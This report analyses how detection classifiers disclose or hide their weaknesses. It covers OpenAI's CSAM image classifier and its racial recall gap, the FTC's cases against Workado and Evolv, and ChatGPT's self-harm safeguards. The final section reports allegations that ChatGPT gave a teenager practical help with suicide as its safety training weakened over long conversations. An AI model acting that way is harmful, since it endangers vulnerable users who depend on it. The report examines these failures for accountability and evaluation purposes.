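### What the card covers

The card describes the classifier's design, training data, intended uses and limitations. It includes an offline evaluation on stored images with known labels and an online evaluation on real traffic. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and test the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases.

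This arrangement avoids the legal problem, but the training and test images come from the same source. Several hallucination detectors did well when tested on data from the same source as their training data, but did no better than chance on data from elsewhere. Past cases are also the ones somebody noticed and reported, so the test may under-represent what earlier tools and moderators tended to miss.

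The offline evaluation covers both photographs and AI-generated images. ROOST reports that the card discloses weaker results on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A separate signal indicates whether abusive material may be AI-generated.

The card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. As with the Gemini probes, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when the target is rare. For example, a classifier might catch 85% of abusive images and flag 1% of harmless ones. About 99% of its flags would be correct on a test set that is half abusive, but fewer than 1% would be correct if one upload in 10,000 were abusive.

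### Results on real uploads

The figure in most of the publicity comes from user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

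How much this reduces false alarms depends on what share of the old tool's flags were correct. If 10% were correct, every 1,000 flags contained 100 abusive images and 900 harmless ones. The new classifier would flag 520 images to find the same 100, leaving 420 false alarms, a drop of 53%. If 40% of the old flags were correct, false alarms would fall from 600 to 120, or by 80%. In both cases reviewers have about half as many images to look at, which matters because the job can harm their mental health.

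The estimate does not show how many abusive images the classifier misses. Reviewers normally never see an image that neither tool flags, so the comparison leaves it out. The new classifier could also find more images of some children and fewer of others without changing the total. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) adds that the images came from ChatGPT and that results may differ on other services.

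Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure:

| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abusive material | Precision, for the highest scores only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall, for one kind of image |

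Readers can't rank or average these results. The 28% of flags that fal's reviewers didn't confirm as new abusive material may include known material, so they aren't necessarily all mistakes. The rate at invideo AI depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as the classifier.

### The gap for Black children

The card's most important result is in its section on demographic performance. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The table converts these rates into numbers of images.

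| Per 1,000 abusive images | Tagged as Black | Other group with the lowest recall | Other group with the highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 613 | 845 | 903 |
| Missed | 387 | 155 | 97 |

The classifier therefore misses 232 to 290 more images per 1,000 when the child is tagged as Black than it does for the other groups, or 2.5 to 4 times as many.

The classifier's 61.3% recall for Black children is almost certainly far above chance. At chance, it would also flag 61.3% of harmless images, and no platform could use it. If it flags 1% of harmless images in every group, recall minus the false positive rate is about 60 percentage points for Black children and 84 to 89 points for the other groups. A reporting rule that listed only domains where the classifier performs at chance would omit this gap.

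It is still a serious failure domain. Anyone can describe the affected group in advance, and the classifier misses more than a third of the abusive images of that group. New material is also the most likely to show a child who is still being abused, according to François and colleagues, so missing an image can mean losing a chance to intervene. Overall recall would barely reflect the gap. If 5% of the test images showed Black children and recall on the rest were 87%, overall recall would be 85.7%.

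The gap can also distort what people know about abuse. ROOST notes that hotline figures reflect what companies detect and report, not the true volume. If there were equal numbers of abusive images of Black children and of children in one other group, Black children would appear in only 40% to 42% of the images this classifier caught. Developers who later train on reported cases would then have fewer examples of the children the classifier already misses most.

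### What false positive rates and group sizes add

Recall by group shows a gap, but false positive rates by group would help show whether the threshold is unsuitable for images of Black children or the classifier is worse at telling abusive images of them from harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for those images would fix the problem only in the first case. In the second, it would cause more false alarms than in other groups.

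A rough calculation shows how much the false positive rate would differ between the two cases. Assume that scores for abusive and harmless images follow bell curves of equal spread, and that the classifier flags 1% of harmless images in the group with 84.5% recall. If it separated abusive from harmless images equally well for Black children, its false positive rate for them would be only about 0.1%. A measured rate close to 1% would mean that it is worse at recognising abuse of Black children. The false positive rate also matters because a false flag can expose an innocent family's photographs to a stranger's review and put an account at risk.

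The larger the test groups, the more precisely the gap is known. A rate of 61.3% requires a group of at least 31 images, of which the classifier would have caught 19. The table gives 95% intervals for the gap between Black children and the group at 84.5%, using that size and two larger ones and assuming both groups are equally large.

| Images per group | Recall for Black children | Gap |
|---|---|---|
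| 31 | 44% to 78% | 2 to 45 points |
| 100 | 52% to 71% | 11 to 35 points |
| 1,000 | 58% to 64% | 19 to 27 points |

So the gap would probably be real even in a very small test, but its size would be almost unknown. These intervals also assume that the images are independent, but several images from one case may show the same child in the same room. Removing duplicate files doesn't fix this, so it also helps to know how many separate cases the images come from.

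Results for combinations of factors, such as age and race, would also help. The classifier performs worse on the youngest children, so if the images tagged as Black showed younger children on average, age would explain some of the racial gap. Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting combined results for similar reasons when they first proposed model cards.

Rodriguez and colleagues object to the racial tags because US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. François and colleagues had asked for results by skin tone. If the tags contain random mistakes, those mistakes mix the groups together and make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

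### What the reviewers of the card still ask for

Rodriguez and colleagues are favourable overall, crediting OpenAI with making the disparity visible and calling the sections on limitations and evaluation particularly valuable. They have some stake in the matter, since François leads ROOST, which connected the classifier to Coop at launch, and Mitchell helped invent model cards. But they state the disparity plainly and say that OpenAI should investigate its causes and demonstrate improvement.

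Rodriguez and colleagues ask the same of every other supplier. Researchers have found racial disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years, so it is reasonable to expect them in Thorn's and Google's classifiers too. Without cards for those tools, outsiders can't tell whether they do better or worse than 61.3%. A platform that rejected OpenAI's classifier because of this figure and bought one with no published figures might end up with a larger gap. Rodriguez and colleagues also want better categories than the US racial ones and better performance across age groups. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform quite differently.

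Comparing suppliers requires a common test, and François and colleagues had proposed one in April. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, would keep a set of verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models to the server, which would run them and release only the scores, so no developer would need to hold the images. The scores would be broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, in a standard format suitable for a model card. François and colleagues compare this with the secure systems that let researchers analyse medical records without taking copies.

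The proposal deals well with the legal obstacle and would make publishing first less risky, since every supplier's figures could appear side by side. But a developer that can submit many versions can gradually tune its model to the test, so the operator would have to restrict submissions or replace images. A set drawn only from NCMEC's past cases might also favour classifiers trained on the same collection, and a closed server can't measure precision on a particular platform's traffic. OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. Rebecca Portnoff is leading research at ROOST, which has already begun, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

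### What a deployer should change

Most of the useful responses to the gap apply to all images, because a lower threshold for images of Black children would require software to guess the race of the child in every upload. That software would make its own mistakes, and few platforms would want to run it.

A platform can lower its threshold for everyone. If it gets anything like OpenAI's 48% reduction in flags, it could use some of the saved review time to check images with somewhat lower scores. If images of Black children tend to get lower scores, a queue sorted by score puts them at the back even when they pass the threshold. Reviewers could choose some cases by other criteria, such as a user's report or an account's history.

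Other signals can catch what the classifier misses. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends a visible way for users to report content and layers of detection, which may include hash matching, text signals, keywords and blocked web addresses. Few of these depend on what a child looks like. A second image classifier might help, but only if it misses different images. If it also had a recall of 61.3% for Black children, the two together would miss about 150 images per 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but still 387 if both missed the same images. A tool trained on a different collection is more likely to help, though no published figures confirm this.

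Deployers should also check whether the gap exists on their own service by reviewing a sample of images that score just below the threshold. If Black children make up a clearly larger share of the abusive images in that sample than of the abusive images the classifier flagged, the platform probably has the same problem. Sampling at random from all unflagged uploads would be impractical, because if one upload in 10,000 is abusive and the classifier catches 85% of those, reviewers would find one missed image in about 67,000. Only organisations with trained reviewers can do this check, but OpenAI approves a platform to use the classifier only if it can already review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

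The card's results apply only to still images, so video needs to be covered separately. Thorn and Google both offer classifiers that accept video, but their error rates are unpublished.

Developers who rely on OpenAI's general moderation model face a worse gap. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI's documentation says that an image sent without text scores 0 in text-only categories. In a log, that 0 looks the same as a confident finding that the image is harmless. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to that model.

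The card describes the version of the classifier that OpenAI tested in 2026. Developers access the classifier through a name that ends in "latest", and if OpenAI assigns that name to a newer version, both the 61.3% and any threshold based on the card may be out of date. A deployer should record which version it tested and repeat the check after an update.

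## Two detectors sold without their limits: Workado and Evolv

Workado and Evolv advertised high overall performance and left out the inputs on which their detectors did badly, whereas OpenAI published its image classifier's weaknesses at release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case for deceptive advertising against each company. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text. Evolv sells weapons scanners for the entrances of schools and stadiums. Its case comes from physical security, but it is relevant here because the scanner failed on a clear set of inputs and a student was hurt.

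### A detector for research abstracts, sold to marketers

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, offered its AI Content Detector for free from November 2022 and added a $49 monthly subscription in September 2023. The tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how machine-like it seemed. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

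According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a free model that the company had not built or trained. Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on machine-written academic text. Their model card, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports that they trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its accuracy on other abstracts was 98.2%, a result the card labels "in-domain". The students also put the domain in the model's name, RoBERTa-academic-detector. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, and its adverts mentioned neither the model's name nor the "in-domain" label.

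The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results online. Its best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own and advertised the academic result for every kind of text. It also promised to catch text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard, although the model had been trained only on AI text from ChatGPT. This claim was also untested, and it was risky. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, found that trained detectors of this type keep a high recall on familiar data but perform unevenly on text from other generations of AI models.

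### Was it a coin toss?

When the FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025, it put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, and the head of its consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% in the complaint is recall, the share of AI-written texts that the detector flagged. A coin toss would flag 50% of AI-written texts, but it would also flag 50% of human-written texts, and the 53.2% doesn't measure how often the detector flagged those.

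The complaint gives no false positive rate, but the 74.5% accuracy figure allows an estimate. If half the texts in that test were AI-written and the 53.2% recall comes from the same test, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of human texts that the detector correctly identifies. That share must then be 95.8%, so the false positive rate is about 4%. A similar calculation from the precision and recall on the model card gives the rate for research abstracts.

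| Text | AI-written texts flagged | Human-written texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 99.7% | about 3% | 98.2% |
| Non-academic text | 53.2% | about 4%, if the assumptions hold | 74.5% |
| Any text, by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On these assumptions, recall minus the false positive rate is 49 points on non-academic text, which is far above chance. This conclusion doesn't depend on the even split, because a detector that flagged 53.2% of all texts at random could be at most 53.2% accurate on any mix. If both figures come from the same test, the model was not flagging texts at random. It rarely flagged human writing and missed almost half of the AI writing. A lower threshold might have caught some of the missed texts, but the published figures are not enough to tell how many.

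This matters a great deal to a teacher, for example, who would wrongly suspect about 4 in 100 honest students with this detector, but about 53 in 100 with a detector that had the same recall and performed at chance. The coin-toss comparison is fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether it will pass as human, because accuracy equals recall when there are no human-written texts. The complaint makes the comparison for this kind of user, but the announcement extends it to everyone.

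The advert was badly wrong in any case, because an accuracy of 74.5% means 255 errors in 1,000 texts, compared with 17 at the advertised 98.3%. Workado even presented false positives as a strength on its website, saying the tool was so good that it would flag human writing that sounded robotic.

### What Workado has to do

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* became final on 21 August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them each time it makes or repeats them. Qualified people must have done the tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must also be timely, which is a sensible condition because new AI models keep appearing.

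The order lists the records that Workado has to keep:

- the test data, where it came from and how much of it belongs to each class
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the expected uses
- statistical analyses, including confusion matrices (the counts of right and wrong verdicts for each class)
- any test or complaint that contradicts a claim

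Under these rules, Workado would have had to explain in writing why research abstracts were suitable for testing a detector used on marketing copy. The required records cover much of what a good model card contains, but Workado only has to keep them and show them to the FTC on request.

The FTC's documents are inconsistent about whether Workado must also post a statement about the evidence for its claims. The *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post one on the relevant product pages within a day of making a claim. Neither the *Decision and Order* (2025) as proposed in April nor the final order contains this duty, but both refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which is missing from the text. The most likely explanation is that someone cut the provision from a draft and overlooked the references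 to it.

Only the order binds Workado, and in letters to commenters the FTC declined two requests to add to its terms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado disclose on its website how well its detectors work. EPIC (2025), a privacy research group in Washington, asked for independent testing before Workado could make any further claims, because customers cannot check accuracy themselves. The FTC replied that the existing terms were adequate and that a company's evidence can include independent tests.

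The order also requires Workado to email a prescribed notice to everyone who subscribed to its detectors. The notice says that the company claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC says it had no proof, and that it has stopped making the claim. It doesn't mention academic text, the 74.5% or the 53.2%, and it ends with Workado's hope that customers will use the tool to improve their writing. Customers who still use the detector therefore have to look up the case to find out where it fails.

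The order runs for 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. It imposes no fine for the original adverts and requires no refunds.

### A knife at a school entrance

Evolv's scanner, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry through it. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) recounts that Evolv advertised that visitors would not need to stop, take off their backpacks or empty their pockets. The scanner therefore has to distinguish weapons from laptops inside visitors' bags.

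The FTC alleged in its complaint that Evolv had promised much more than its Express scanner could do. Evolv had advertised that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. The company's chief executive said in 2021 that it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", the BBC reported. By the time of the complaint, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

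The school district of Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on Evolv scanners. On 31 October 2022, a student at its Proctor High School reportedly carried a seven-inch knife (nine inches, according to an ABC News reporter) through a scanner in his backpack and stabbed an 18-year-old student in the corridor. The victim had several wounds to his head, neck, face, back and hand, his lawyer told the BBC. The victim later sued Evolv for misrepresenting its technology, and Evolv has broadly denied his allegations.

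School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. The figure must mean the share of harmless visitors who set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false, because so few students carry weapons that nearly every alarm would be false at either setting. In a school of 1,000 students, a 50% rate means about 500 unnecessary searches every morning. Searching every second student without the scanner would take as much work and could find about half the knives, so finding half is chance level for this setting.

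### Why a higher sensitivity was not enough

Raising a scanner's sensitivity is the same as lowering a classifier's threshold. The scanner detects more knives, but it also flags more harmless objects, such as water bottles. The number of extra false alarms for each extra knife detected depends on how much the sensor's readings differ between knives and harmless objects, and the sensitivity setting doesn't change that difference.

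No published figures show how many knives Express catches at each setting, but one earlier test allows a rough calculation. The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that Express missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, which would be 10 misses. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 61%. The calculation assumes that the scanner catches the other 58% at a false alarm rate of 25%, roughly Utica's rate before the change, and that readings for knives and for harmless objects follow bell curves of equal spread. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical weapon that is much easier to tell apart from harmless objects, which the scanner catches 99% of the time at the same setting.

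| False alarm rate | Knives caught | Weapon with a strong signal caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 91% |
| 25% | 58% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 78% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

The figures are only illustrative, since they combine a test result with the alarm rate of a school where nobody ran that test. They show why changing the setting is a poor way to fix missed knives. Even with twice as many false alarms, the detector would still miss about one knife in five, and to catch 95% it would have to stop more than three-quarters of harmless visitors. With the strong signal, the school could cut false alarms to 5% and still catch nine weapons in ten. No single setting therefore suits both rifles and knives, and one that works for rifles may fail for knives.

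In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. Belts are a better idea than a lower threshold because they keep objects that resemble weapons, such as laptops and binders, out of the scan. But as the FTC pointed out, they also remove the main reason to buy Express instead of a metal detector.

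Education Week (2023) reports that the Utica school district replaced Express at its high school with airport-style metal detectors and bag scanners, but kept it in its elementary and middle schools. High school students now take longer to get in, but administrators are more confident that the new equipment will find knives.

### What the tests found and what schools heard

According to the BBC, the people who ran the walk-throughs said Evolv should inform potential clients. The results became public only after IPVM, a company that analyses security products, used a freedom of information request to obtain an unredacted test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4). Until then, only Evolv had controlled the report.

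Evolv marketed NCS4's work as "third party validation" by a fully independent body. In its second count, the FTC alleged that Evolv hid its part in the report. As Ferguson summarises the allegation, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information about Express, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. For a buyer, this is worse than having no report, because a careful school official who asked for independent evidence would have received some with the unfavourable parts removed.

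Evolv says it was open with school districts about the scanner's limits. Utica's acting superintendent, Brian Nolan, disputes this for his district. In an interview with Louisville Public Media (2023), he said Express was good at finding assault rifles and machetes but not the knives that high school students are most likely to carry. Even an accurate average detection rate across all weapons would mislead a school, because it would include weapons that students are unlikely to carry. Nolan also said the system had twice missed a state trooper's service weapon, so its weakness may not be limited to knives.

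### Evolv's reply and the settlement

Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations, admitted no wrongdoing and welcomed the fact that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Its interim chief executive said the inquiry was about past marketing language.

He is right that the case concerned advertising. The settlement lets Evolv keep selling the same scanner, and no court has ruled on how well it works. But the FTC alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity, which seems a clear challenge to its effectiveness. "Fundamental effectiveness" is also too general to help a school, because a scanner can be effective against rifles and still miss many knives.

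Some customers are satisfied. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* quotes a district that calls its scanners an "effective deterrent" and links them to a drop in weapons on campus. Scanners can provide the benefit of deterrence even when they detect poorly, at least until students learn what gets through. NBC Chicago reports that the scanners in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over harmless items such as laptops. Neither district can say how many weapons its scanners missed, because a missed weapon usually leaves no record.

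A judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading or unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs, test results or any other material aspect of performance. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. A school that cancelled owed no further fees but got no refund.

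The right to cancel excluded any school or district that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more units, or had added units more than 45 days after it first used the scanners. The likely reason is that these customers had seen for themselves how Express performed. That experience would reveal false alarms, which staff see every morning, but not necessarily missed knives, since a school could run a month-long pilot, miss several and never find out. The order didn't require Evolv to notify the excluded schools. The notice that other schools received says only that the FTC called some marketing claims misleading and doesn't mention knives.

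The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC had the authority to impose even this limited remedy. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the case but argued that the section of the law the FTC was using didn't allow it to rewrite contracts. Ferguson voted for the remedy but said it was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Both cited a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that the section doesn't allow the FTC to recover money for customers, so schools that relied on a false claim cannot expect refunds this way.

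### Whether a seller can stay silent

Both orders apply the rule that a seller needs evidence for a performance claim before making it. They differ mostly in scope and in what customers receive.

| | Workado | Evolv |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | How well its products detect AI-generated content | Any material aspect of any product's performance |
| Must keep tests that contradict a claim | Yes | Not specifically, but must keep customer complaints |
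| Customers receive | An email | Some schools: a notice and a right to cancel; all others: nothing |
| Must publish results for each kind of input | No | No |
| Must get independent tests | No | No |

The orders require Workado and Evolv to have evidence for any claims they make about performance. But if a company makes no such claims, its order doesn't require it to disclose a known weakness. The orders apply only to these two companies. Other sellers are subject to the general ban on deception, which states have also invoked in lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety claims.

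But it is hard to sell a product without saying anything about it. Both orders cover implied claims, and Evolv's includes claims made through a product name or an illustration. A company that advertises a "weapons detector" for high schools arguably implies that it finds knives, so leaving out a known weakness could make the advert misleading. The FTC's count about the NCS4 report relied on this kind of omission. But both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how much a general description implies.

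EPIC asked the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This definition doesn't depend on the seller's claims, so it could in principle also cover a seller that knows about a dangerous gap and says nothing. The FTC replied that it uses this power when the facts justify it and that its existing allegations fit Workado's conduct.

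The rule currently makes published figures more trustworthy but gives sellers no reason to publish them. Workado can comply by no longer making its accuracy claims, and its email to customers says it has stopped. OpenAI needs evidence for the 61.3% recall it published for images of Black children, but a competitor that publishes no figures needs no evidence. Fourteen months after the Evolv order, Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found that more schools were buying AI weapons detection and that hard data on it was still lacking.

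Buyers can make some use of the rule too. A school could ask Evolv in writing for the share of knives Express misses and its false alarm rate at the setting the school would use. The order covers claims made in connection with a sale, so Evolv would need evidence for its answer.

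## ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress can weaken as a conversation grows longer. That day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. ChatGPT's protection against self-harm has more parts than the single detectors that Workado and Evolv each sold. It combines a trained model, classifiers and rules about what happens after a flag, and each can fail separately.

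### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's layered safeguards against self-harm. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and refer people to crisis lines. Classifiers look for answers that go against this training and block them, with stricter protection for minors. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests a break.

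OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also said the system had let through content it should have blocked, usually "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

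Conversation length is a convenient failure domain because software can count messages. But OpenAI didn't say how many messages make a conversation long, or how much less reliable the safeguards become. A parent could not tell whether the warning applied after 30 messages or 3,000. (Length also defeated Google DeepMind's simplest probes, but only because harmless text diluted a short attack.)

### What the Raines allege

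The *First Amended Complaint* by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, gives figures for what OpenAI's moderation system allegedly recorded between September 2024 and Adam's death on 11 April 2025.

| Alleged record | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 90% | 23 |
| Flags per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
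| Flags per week by April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last photograph he sent | 0% |
| Conversations that the system stopped | none |

The lawyers present these scores as records made at the time. But the complaint attributes the 0% to the Moderation API, a service through which OpenAI offers its classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run some of the material through it afterwards. In that case, the scores would be evidence of what the classifier can detect, but not of what OpenAI's systems registered while Adam was alive.

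### Danger that the classifier missed

Adam sent the last photograph hours before he died, and it was directly related to his plan. If the 0% figure is correct, the classifier missed it completely.

The self-harm categories cover images, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). If ChatGPT used this version, the score came from assessing the image, unlike the automatic 0 that images get in text-only categories. The document gives performance figures only for text, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.841 for self-harm in general, 0.826 for statements of intent and 0.673 for instructions. This measure summarises precision over all levels of recall. At chance it equals the share of harmful items in the test, which OpenAI doesn't give, so readers can't tell how far above chance the classifier is. The document also gives no results by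 conversation length.

Edelson PC also cites OpenAI documentation that lists the accuracy of self-harm detection as up to 99.8%. This can be consistent with the lower figures, because even a poor classifier can have high accuracy when harmful items are rare.

The photograph may have been hard to judge without the months of conversation before it. The lawyers allege that OpenAI had technology to analyse whole conversations. They describe what it "would have revealed" in Adam's case, but don't allege that OpenAI ran it.

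### Danger that the classifier caught

The lack of follow-up on the 377 flagged messages is a different failure, which a better classifier would not have fixed. Just over half of these messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold was already low. Even a threshold of 90% would have flagged 23 messages. OpenAI has promised to adjust its thresholds, which addresses danger that the classifier misses but does not ensure that anyone follows up on its flags.

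In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described human review only for users who planned to harm other people. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it described no other way for a self-harm flag to reach a person. OpenAI was still exploring ways to let users contact a relative or friend, or have ChatGPT do it for them.

OpenAI said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts can be true, since the model may have repeated its advice without any flag ever leading to further action.

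Counting flags per user would have made the pattern easier to see. Edelson PC puts Adam's use at more than 300 chats a day by April, apparently meaning messages. Twenty flags in a week would be only about 1% of at least 2,100 messages. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 at random, a user who sent 2,100 harmless messages a week would get about two false flags, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in a trillion. In practice, false flags cluster, for instance when a student is writing a story about suicide, so 20 in a week would be a good reason for a trained person to look, but not proof of a crisis.

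It is less clear what that person should do next. The Raines argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, just as it refuses requests for copyrighted text. But this could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, so a flag that leads to a counsellor seems better than one that only ends the conversation.

### Safeguards that weakened in the model itself

The third failure is in ChatGPT's answers, which the lawyers allege moved from sympathetic replies to practical help with suicide over several months. This fits OpenAI's description of safety training that degrades, but the complaint also offers another explanation, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse such conversations with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation".

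If the instructions were at fault, the model should have given bad answers in short conversations too. If the effect of its safety training weakened as conversations grew longer, the same question would get a safe answer early on and an unsafe one later. Both problems could have contributed, and Adam's transcripts alone aren't enough to distinguish their effects, because his questions also changed over the course of the conversations.

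### What OpenAI had published before

The Raines allege that OpenAI concealed the weakness. Its earlier publications support part of that allegation.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers the model that Adam used. Outside testers held multi-turn conversations with it, so the complaint is overstated if it means that OpenAI tested only single questions. But the card's scores for disallowed content, 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, don't separate short conversations from long ones. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* reported that OpenAI warned about extended interaction, but the warning concerned social norms, such as users getting used to interrupting.

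OpenAI published the first clear sign of a problem on 17 July 2025, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*. It wrote that its recent models were close to perfect on the standard safety test, which was no longer informative. It introduced a harder, multi-turn test based on real use, on which its o3 model gave acceptable answers to 89.4% of the items about self-harm instructions and 86.6% of those about self-harm intent.

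OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) followed in August with figures for GPT-4o. The table shows the share of answers that automatic graders did not judge unsafe.

| Model | Standard test, self-harm | Many turns, intent | Many turns, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

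GPT-4o and o4-mini both have a perfect score on the standard test, but on the harder one, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to more than one in four items about instructions, compared with one in ten for o4-mini. Anyone who chose between them on the standard score would have missed this difference.

The Raines' lawyers reasonably cite the 73.5% figure as evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards fail in realistic conversations. But the figure doesn't establish that length is the cause, because OpenAI's second test had deliberately harder content as well as more turns.

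By July 2025, OpenAI had published evidence that some of its models did worse in realistic conversations than the standard test suggested. None of these results isolates the effect of conversation length, and the figures for GPT-4o appeared nearly four months after Adam's death. Among these documents, the first plain warning is in OpenAI's post of 26 August. OpenAI wrote there that it had "learned over time" about the problem, so it knew before the post, but it didn't say for how long.

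### What later system cards report

OpenAI has since published many more self-harm scores. Its October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card compared the August version of GPT-5 with an update. The GPT-5.1 system card includes what appear to be the same two versions.

| Source and model | Intent | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Addendum: GPT-5, August | 87.4% | 80.5% |
| Addendum: GPT-5, October | 93.3% | 89.0% |
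| GPT-5.1 card: GPT-5 Instant, August | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.1 card: GPT-5 Instant, October | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.1 card: GPT-5.1 Instant | 90.9% | 95.0% |

In the addendum, the October update cuts unsafe answers about intent from 12.6% to 6.7%, but in the later card it makes no difference to that rate. Either the versions differ slightly or the test changed, so a reader can't track progress from one card to the next.

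Newer models do not always handle self-harm better. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that the share of acceptable answers on self-harm rose from 83.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 93.6% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. Images remained a problem after the Raine case, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking had become worse at self-harm prompts that included them.

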